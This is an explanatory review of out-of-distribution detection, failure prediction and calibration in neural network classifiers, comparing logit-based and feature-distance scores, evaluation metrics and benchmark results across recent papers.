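# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation in neural networks: goals and blind spots

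## What are these methods supposed to do?

Out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimation and robustness testing are three families of methods for finding out when a neural network's answers should not be trusted. A neural network is a program with many adjustable parameters, which training adjusts on examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble those examples, but they also produce outputs for inputs that resemble none of them, and those outputs may look no different. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

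In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. The classifier has learned whatever features separate cats from dogs. If the airplane shares some of these features with dogs, the classifier may label it "dog" with high confidence, even though an airplane looks nothing like either animal.

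The last steps of the computation show why some answer always comes out. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the one before. The numbers in a hidden layer, usually the last one, are the network's features. A final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits. Then a function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

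$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the airplane produces a logit of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". Then "dog" receives a probability of 54.6 / (2.7 + 54.6), or about 95%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so nothing is left for "neither". They also depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of −9 and −6 give the same 95%, even if such low values might have been a sign that the picture fits neither class. The model works as if no classes existed beyond those in its training data, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption.

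A detector adds a second output to the classifier. It computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept or flag the input. The score may come from the logits (the highest softmax probability is the simplest choice), from the features, or from a separate model. In the examples below, a higher score means a more unusual input, though some papers use the opposite convention. Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff. If the classifier was trained on dogs, a stricter threshold catches more airplanes but also flags more dogs by mistake.

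### Unfamiliar in what sense?

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A distribution describes which inputs a source produces and how often. Two different distributions can overlap, so it may be impossible to tell which one a single input came from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. It requires practically all of the OOD distribution's probability to lie in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet that condition relative to a dataset of animals, but scans from two hospitals with slightly different machines probably do not.

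Semantic shift introduces classes that the model was not trained to recognize, such as the airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of them. Formally, under covariate shift the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

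Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". A collection of blurry dog images comes from a different distribution by the plain definition, so the disagreement is about how a system should handle such inputs.

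Researchers further divide semantic shift by difficulty. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near OOD and an airplane far OOD. Benchmarks apply this division to whole datasets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. According to the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets have only semantic shift, while far sets add an obvious covariate shift. A detector can therefore succeed on the far sets by picking up the change of style alone. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes make closeness of meaning hard to judge, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and the far sets are those on which the detectors did better.

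Safety engineers instead draw the boundary around the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Hodge and colleagues consider a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's intended domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training, and a comparison with the training data would not reveal that gap.

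### Five goals that go under similar names

The safety problem and the first standard method both date from 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) described a model that learns from one distribution and then has to work on another. They wanted the model to often perform well on the new data, and to recognize when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One of their examples was a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, the same harsh cleaning materials could do a lot of harm, and the robot might try to wash a pet with soap. They also warned that the covariate shift assumption, that the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, can't be tested when the new data have no labels.

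A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, distinguished detecting examples the classifier will get wrong from detecting examples that come from a different distribution. They used the highest softmax probability as the score for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) places OOD detection in one framework with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection, related problems that already had names.

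Papers on these methods name at least five goals, often in the same introduction. OOD detection proper means noticing that an input comes from a different source than the training data, so the right response depends only on where the input came from. Failure prediction means noticing a probable error, so the right response depends on whether this particular classifier's label is correct. Calibration means reporting confidence that matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Robustness, or OOD generalization, means staying accurate when the data changes, which calls for a good answer without an alarm. Explanation means showing what in the input led to a prediction, for instance with a heat map over the picture. Valdenegro-Toro reports some agreement that people need both an explanation and a statement of confidence before they can trust a model.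 These are separate outputs, though, and an explanation of a wrong answer may not look wrong.

The table sets out what each goal demands of the cat-dog classifier and its detector on four inputs.

| Input | Notice a different source | Notice a probable error | Report honest confidence | Stay accurate under change | Explain the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo with a cat and a dog in it | Accept | Flag | Near 50% for each class | No change to cope with | Both animals contributed |
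| Noisy photo of a dog, classified correctly | Flag | Accept | As high as the accuracy on such photos | Keep answering "dog" | The dog's shape, if that is what the network used |
| Airplane | Flag | Flag | Low for both classes, which softmax cannot express | No correct label available | The parts of the airplane that favored "dog" |
| Ordinary photo of a cat, classified as "dog" | Accept | Flag | No higher than the accuracy on similar photos | No change to cope with | Whatever in the photo favored "dog" |

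OOD detection and failure prediction both call for rejecting the airplane, since every available label is wrong. They differ on the other three inputs. For example, a detector of unfamiliar data is right to accept the misclassified cat, but a user who relies on it to catch errors gets a wrong answer without a warning.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticized most work on OOD detection for stating that its purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, then testing instead whether the score matches an "outlier label" that ignores the classifier's answer. Their example is a classifier for apes and bears. A meerkat or a house number is plainly a new class, but an ape of a kind missing from the training data is harder to place, and the classifier may well label it correctly. When they compared how well confidence scores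 catch errors, scores favored in OOD detection did best on inputs from an entirely different context, but plain softmax-based scores beat them widely under covariate shift. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) likewise found OOD detection methods poorly suited to catching errors.

A change in training can also help with one goal while hurting another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 twice, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix made the network slightly more accurate and better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but it made the network's confidence a worse guide to which of its answers on ID images were wrong. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input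 is ID and one for whether the predicted label is right. The extra score helped clearly with far OOD inputs but only marginally with near ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy on ID data was an unreliable indicator of how well detectors worked on those networks.

### How researchers score a detector

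Papers mostly report two numbers. Suppose a detector gives four ID photographs of cats and dogs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and gives four OOD pictures scores of 0.15 (a fox), 0.5 (a wolf), 0.8 (an airplane) and 0.9 (a house).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Four OOD and four ID pictures make 16 pairs. The fox outranks one ID picture, the wolf three, and the airplane and the house all four, so the detector ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

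FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID photographs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.6. The detector then also accepts the fox and the wolf, and FPR@95 is 50%. This figure depends largely on the most unusual ID inputs. If the photograph at 0.6 had scored 0.95 instead, AUROC would fall to 0.63, but FPR@95 would jump to 100%, because a threshold high enough to accept that photograph also accepts every OOD input.

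A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still accept many OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with image crops from another dataset as OOD inputs. AUROC was 0.953, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold. Their own method reduced that to 4.3%. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get higher probabilities, so the same probabilities separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

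Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the "positive" class, which gives the definition of FPR@95 above, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Read literally, Zhang and colleagues' FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the eight pictures, that would be 75% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Both measures also depend on which inputs the evaluator has labeled ID, so the earlier disagreement about the blurry dog affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet in the usual way, then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID side. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The softmax baseline fell from 0.760 to 0.608 with the same network and the same OOD images, because ranking an altered picture of a known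 class as more unusual than an unknown object now counted as a mistake.

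## Does low confidence mean that an input is unfamiliar?

The simplest detectors use only the logits. The classifier already computes these for every input, so using them requires no retraining or new data. The table gives four common logit-based scores and their values for two inputs to a three-class classifier.

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unusual input | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (2, −2, −3) |
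|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | Low | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | High | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | Low | 5 | 2 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | High | −5.02 | −2.02 |

Each logit is 3 lower for the second input than for the first, so softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, and MSP and entropy are the same for both. Maximum logit and energy also depend on how large the logits are, and by both measures the second input is more unusual.

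MSP, the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses only the top probability, while entropy uses all of them. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have an MSP of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, because the second set spreads the remaining probability over two classes instead of one.

Energy is closely related to two of the other scores. It follows from the softmax formula that

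$$\log(\text{MSP}) = \text{energy} + \text{maximum logit}$$

For the first input, −5.02 + 5 is about −0.02, the logarithm of 0.976. When MSP is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so energy is almost exactly the negative of the maximum logit. The two scores differ more when several logits are high. Three logits of 3.93 also give an energy of −5.02, although the classifier then gives each class a probability of one third.

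Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using energy in place of MSP. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. At the 95% threshold, the detector accepted an average of 51% of OOD images with MSP and 33% with energy across six OOD datasets. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC on pictures of textures fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

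Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that inputs with high energy are ones the training source rarely produces. Ordinary classifier training doesn't guarantee this. The training loss for an example is the negative log of the probability the network gives the correct class, which is the same for logits of (5, 1, 0) as for (2, −2, −3), even though their energies differ. The loss therefore doesn't fix the energy of any input, and only experiments can show whether a particular network gives lower energy to familiar inputs.

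### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

All four scores come from a network that learned to choose among known classes. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label applies and is a property of the label probabilities p(y|x). A detector of unfamiliar data needs OOD uncertainty, which concerns p(OOD|x), the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution. One kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. A photograph of a cat next to a dog is ambiguous but familiar, and the unfamiliar airplane may still get a confident label.

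To test the first kind of error, Li and colleagues used the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of its classes. Human annotators had earlier recorded every valid label for each image, so the researchers could take the images with more than one and measure how well the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of 31,807 images from 637 new classes (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023). Yang and colleagues selected these images by hand from the larger collection that ImageNet's thousand classes come from, so they look much like ImageNet's images and differ mainly in what they show.

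The networks ranged from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to a large DINOv2 model pretrained on internet images. They were clearly more uncertain about images with several labels than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The scores should do worst on these ID images, and MSP reaches about 0.8 on ImageNet as a whole against the same OOD set. Still, a system that processes many crowded scenes would often flag ordinary pictures.

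The opposite error occurs when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labeled many of them "truck", with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks. They found the same problem in full-size ImageNet classifiers, which were about as confident on images from the "Striped" class of a texture dataset as on ImageNet photographs. All the logit-based scores performed close to chance.

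Li and colleagues measured how common this failure is by testing 14 models on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of species from iNaturalist. FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for each of the other three scores, so a typical detector accepted well over half of the OOD images. The results varied a lot between models. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the images with ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the maximum logit instead reduced the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

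Another test used text. BART, a language model, was trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and it was right on 96% of ID examples. The OOD examples came from SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia. On SNLI, FPR@95 was between 95% and 96% for all four scores. Random scores would give 95%, so the four scores were useless for detecting the change. On QNLI, the detailed results range from 83% to 88%, although the paper's main text gives a figure above 92%.

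SNLI poses the same three-way task as Multi-NLI, so moving from one to the other is a covariate shift, and the model may well have answered most of the SNLI examples correctly. If so, its high confidence was a reasonable guide to whether its answers were right, even though it didn't indicate that the examples came from a new source.

Li and colleagues' central argument is that if pictures of a dog and a truck produce the same logits, no formula applied to the logits can separate them. The argument doesn't depend on any one dataset, but how often this happens depends on what the network has learned. A network that distinguishes a thousand classes needs far more varied features than one that distinguishes two. Among 54 models they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC with MSP. But some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on the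 collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so its pictures weren't really new to those models.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of classifiers becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU is a function, max(0, t), that many networks apply between layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theorem is about multiplying all the numbers in an input x by an increasingly large factor α.

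A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, the scaled input αx moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later, and since there are finitely many of them, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

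$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

If the slope is 1.5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and the constants are zero, the difference between the logits is 0.5α. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10, and 99.995% at α = 20, even though the input has not become more like a dog. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before softmax, only delays this effect, because the difference still grows without limit as α increases.

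Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs as OOD. This follows directly for MSP and entropy, because the probabilities come to resemble those of a perfectly clear training example. The result for maximum logit and energy depends on the sign of the largest slope. If it is positive, the largest logit keeps rising and the input looks more and more familiar. If all the slopes are negative, every logit keeps falling, and both scores will eventually flag the input even though the top probability is close to 1.

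The theorem rests on three conditions:

- The network must be linear within each region. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling. It doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of most language models and many recent image models, because their attention and normalization steps aren't linear in this sense.
- No two classes may have exactly the same vector $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. Even then, the result holds for almost all inputs, since two slopes can still tie in rare directions.
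- The inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by 10 is no longer a valid image.

Because of the last condition, the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, and it doesn't explain the airplane's high score. An airplane photograph has pixel values in the same range as a dog photograph, so it isn't far away in the theorem's sense. In a separate experiment, Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise and searched for the smallest factor that brought a classifier to 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they then forced the scaled pixel values back into the valid range, both classifiers were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images. The problem therefore also arises with valid images, though the researchers had constructed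 these to provoke it.

Some classifiers have low confidence on inputs far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and described finding neural networks with a similar guarantee as an important open problem.

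### The case for the simple scores

Despite these failures, more elaborate detectors have had trouble beating the simple ones. Yang and colleagues compared nine detection methods on two tasks, using 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In new-class detection, the detector should flag images of unknown classes and accept all others. In failure detection, it should flag every image that the classifier gets wrong, including all images of unknown classes. The table gives the average AUROC. OpenImage-O is another set of new classes, but its pictures come from a different source than ImageNet's.

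| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Best of the nine methods | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.869 (MSP) |

On OpenImage-O, the best method beat MSP by more than 5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, where the images differ from the training data almost only in class, its lead was less than 1 point. MSP was the best of the nine methods at catching failures, even when the researchers replaced the ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted images, sketches or artistic renderings of the known classes. Its AUROC of 0.869 is far from perfect, but high enough to make MSP useful for deciding which answers a person should check first.

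The maximum logit was slightly better than MSP at finding new classes but worse at finding failures, even though images of new classes also count as failures. Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores ranked individual images. They ranked the new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit rated misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar than MSP did. This improves new-class detection, because those photographs are ID and the detector should accept them, but it makes the detector worse for a user who wants to hear about errors.

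Scores that depend on the size of the logits can also react to changes that don't matter. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognized with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, MSP and energy each rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterward, the figure fell to 95% for MSP and 84% for energy. The same pattern appeared beyond this one picture. When the known classes appeared as sketches, every method tended to rate them as more unusual than photographs of new classes, but MSP made this mistake less often than the other eight.

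In more recent comparisons, the simple scores also perform about as well as the rest on hard cases. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs on five ImageNet benchmarks of 0.816 for MSP, 0.840 for energy and 0.843 for the maximum logit. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, reached 0.872. On the hardest of the five benchmarks, all four scored between 0.72 and 0.73.

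No single formula is best for every network, however. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested MSP and energy on two modern ImageNet classifiers with the same five OOD datasets. With Swin-B, a transformer, MSP accepted 61% of the OOD images on average and energy accepted 78%. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, MSP accepted 78% and energy 50%. The score that worked better on one network was therefore a poor choice for the other. Testing scores on sample OOD data may help to some extent. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that the gain from tuning a single constant this way carried over to other OOD datasets, but most of the gain from fitting more complex detectors did not.

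### Do newer logit-based scores change the picture?

Researchers continue to propose new formulas. LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others:

$$\text{LogitGap} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=2}^{K} (z'_1 - z'_j)$$

where $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$ are the logits sorted from largest to smallest. The idea is that a familiar input tends to produce one high logit and many low ones, while an unfamiliar input produces a flatter pattern. In practice they use only the largest logits, since those of the least likely classes add mostly noise.

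The LogitGap paper presents its score as keeping information that softmax discards. Once the top class is far ahead, softmax probabilities barely change, while LogitGap keeps rising as the gaps grow. But like softmax, LogitGap depends only on differences between logits. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) both have gaps of 4 and 5 below the top class, so both inputs get the average, 4.5, as their score. The paper includes a proof that LogitGap does at least as well as MSP, but only if MSP first divides the logits by a temperature of more than 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that threshold is 1,998. At such temperatures, MSP ranks inputs in almost the same order as LogitGap anyway.

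LogitGap's measured gains are small. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with the names of the classes, using ImageNet as the familiar data and three sets of new classes. LogitGap lowered the average FPR@95 from 79% with the softmax score to 75%. On ImageNet-OOD, it did about as well as the maximum logit, and both accepted roughly three quarters of the OOD images. With a conventional classifier trained on CIFAR-10, LogitGap's average was 35%, compared with 37% for MSP. Energy accepted 48% in the same test, 11 points more than MSP. In the original experiments of Liu and colleagues, which used another network and a partly different selection of OOD data, Energy had accepted 18 points fewer than MSP.

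Other recent work keeps the formulas but changes what goes into them. Many image classifiers average each activation over all positions in the image to get their features. The method of Hassan and colleagues adds a measure of how much the activation varies between positions, then passes the new features through the same final layer to get new logits. On ResNet-50, combining this method with an energy-based score reduced the share of accepted OOD images by about 8% in relative terms. The improvements were larger on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, where the new features were used directly in a distance-based score instead of to compute logits.

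The hardest recent test uses mislabeled images from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the thousand classes. They kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labeled "electric ray". They then tried 21 detectors, including three of the four scores above (all but entropy), on eight classifiers. The best combination, a distance-based score with DINOv3-7B (about 7 billion parameters), still accepted 64.4% of these images at the 95% threshold. The test is unusually hard because the people who checked ImageNet's original labels had also taken these pictures for members of the known classes.

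## Does distance from the training features mean that an input is unfamiliar?

A network discards information when it turns features into logits. ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, computes 2,048 features for each image but only 1,000 logits, and a cat-dog classifier reduces its features to two logits. Two images can therefore have the same logits but different features. Feature-based detectors use this extra information by measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples.

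### How the distance scores work

The best-known of these scores comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works with an already trained classifier and takes three steps:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class c. This gives a class mean, $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract the class mean from the features of every training image and compute the covariance matrix Σ of what remains, pooled over all classes. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class means, and which features vary together.
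3. For a new input with features f(x), compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

$$M(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a displacement more weight in directions where the training features vary less. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 25 and 1. An input 5 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 5²/25 = 1, while an input 5 units away along the second has a squared distance of 5²/1 = 25. The second distance is larger because training images typically lie only about 1 unit from the mean along that feature, compared with about 5 units along the first.

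Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose the cat features have mean (0, 0), the dog features have mean (20, 0), and both classes have variance 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. An input at (10, 0) is halfway between the means, at a squared distance of 4 from each. An input at (0, 5) is at a squared distance of 25 from the cat mean and 41 from the dog mean. If the classes are equally common and their features follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the correct probabilities are 50% for each class at the halfway input and 99.97% for "cat" at the other. The halfway input therefore looks more unusual by softmax probability, even though its Mahalanobis distance is smaller.

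*MahaVar* (2026) notes that the method assumes each class really has such a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for all classes. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such distributions lead to label probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But other distributions can lead to the same probabilities, so softmax probabilities don't imply that the classes are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using softmax. That supports using the distance to tell known classes apart, but it doesn't show that distant inputs are rare.

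*Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a later version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second distance computed from a single mean and covariance for all training features, regardless of class. The paper's own version divides every feature vector by its length before computing the distance, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), this removes the score's dependence on the length of the feature vector.

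*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method also normalizes the features, but it stores the training images' features instead of summarizing them. For a new input, it sorts the distances to all stored images and uses the k-th smallest as the score. If k is 3 and the sorted distances are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.5. A single odd training image nearby therefore can't make the input look familiar. However, each new input requires a search through the stored features.

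### Combining features with logits

*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines information from the features and the logits. It first finds the principal subspace of the training features, which is spanned by the directions in which they vary most. The part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside this subspace is the residual. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant, chosen so that the average result over the training data equals the average largest logit. It then appends the scaled length to the input's real logits as the logit of an extra class, and uses the softmax probability of that class as the detection score.

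Suppose an image has logits of 5, 1 and 0. If its residual is short and gives a virtual logit of 2, the extra class receives a probability of 4.6%. A longer residual that gives a virtual logit of 7 raises this to 88%, although the three real logits are the same. The softmax formula also shows how ViM relates to the energy score:

$$\log \frac{\text{ViM}}{1 - \text{ViM}} = \text{virtual logit} + \text{energy}$$

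ViM therefore ranks inputs by their energy plus a penalty for features that point in directions the training data rarely used.

### Do the distances detect more than confidence does?

Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepted 68% of the OOD images and Mahalanobis distance accepted 45%. Two additions to the Mahalanobis method reduced this to 4%, so they account for most of the improvement over MSP. One slightly alters each image to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean, which makes ID and OOD images easier to separate. The other combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation data.

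More recent tests on ImageNet give less consistent results. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared 12 detectors on one convolutional network and two transformers. Their own score, VNS, measures how much an input would add to the diversity of each class's training features, and weights the results by the classifier's probabilities. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets of new classes, and the other three are far-OOD sets.

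| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.709 | 0.799 | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.575 | 0.765 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.836 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 0.726 | 0.861 | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| VNS | 0.752 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.926 |

The nearest-neighbor score was the best of the 12 detectors on textures, but on SSB-Hard it was much worse than MSP and not far above chance. The relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on every set, but by less than 2 points on SSB-Hard. A user who tested the nearest-neighbor score only on textures would have had no reason to expect its poor result on new objects.

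### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an input comes from the training distribution. An input from a new source can have features similar to those of the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because features shared by cats and dogs were enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks.

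They measured the problem on a larger scale with four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist). They split the errors of the Mahalanobis score into parts by comparing it with detectors that had access to OOD examples, which a real detector wouldn't have.

The strongest of these was an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate the last-layer features of ID images from those of OOD images. When Li and colleagues tested it on images it had not seen, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They attribute its remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible.

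Other errors occur when the features that differ between ID and OOD images are lost among many that don't. For example, if the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary ID image averages d, the number of dimensions, with a standard deviation of √(2d). If an OOD image is ordinary except in one direction, where it lies five standard deviations from the mean, its squared distance is about 25 higher. This increase stands out with 32 dimensions, where the squared distance has a standard deviation of 8, but is easy to miss with 2,000, where the standard deviation is about 63.

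To estimate this loss, Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together to find the directions of greatest variation. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this closed almost the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

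The improvement required knowing which OOD data to expect. With one of the transformers, the researchers selected the 32 directions that best helped detect ImageNet-OOD, then used them to detect textures and iNaturalist. Detection got significantly worse on both. A developer needs OOD examples to choose directions this way, and may choose badly if those examples differ from the OOD inputs the model later receives.

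Weighting the directions by the covariance matrix Σ can help or hurt detection. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance, which uses this weighting, beat Euclidean distance at detecting Tiny ImageNet images with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that weights all directions equally. The Gaussian model then fit the ImageNet features less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. How much the training data varies along a direction therefore doesn't determine how useful that direction is for detecting a particular kind of new input.

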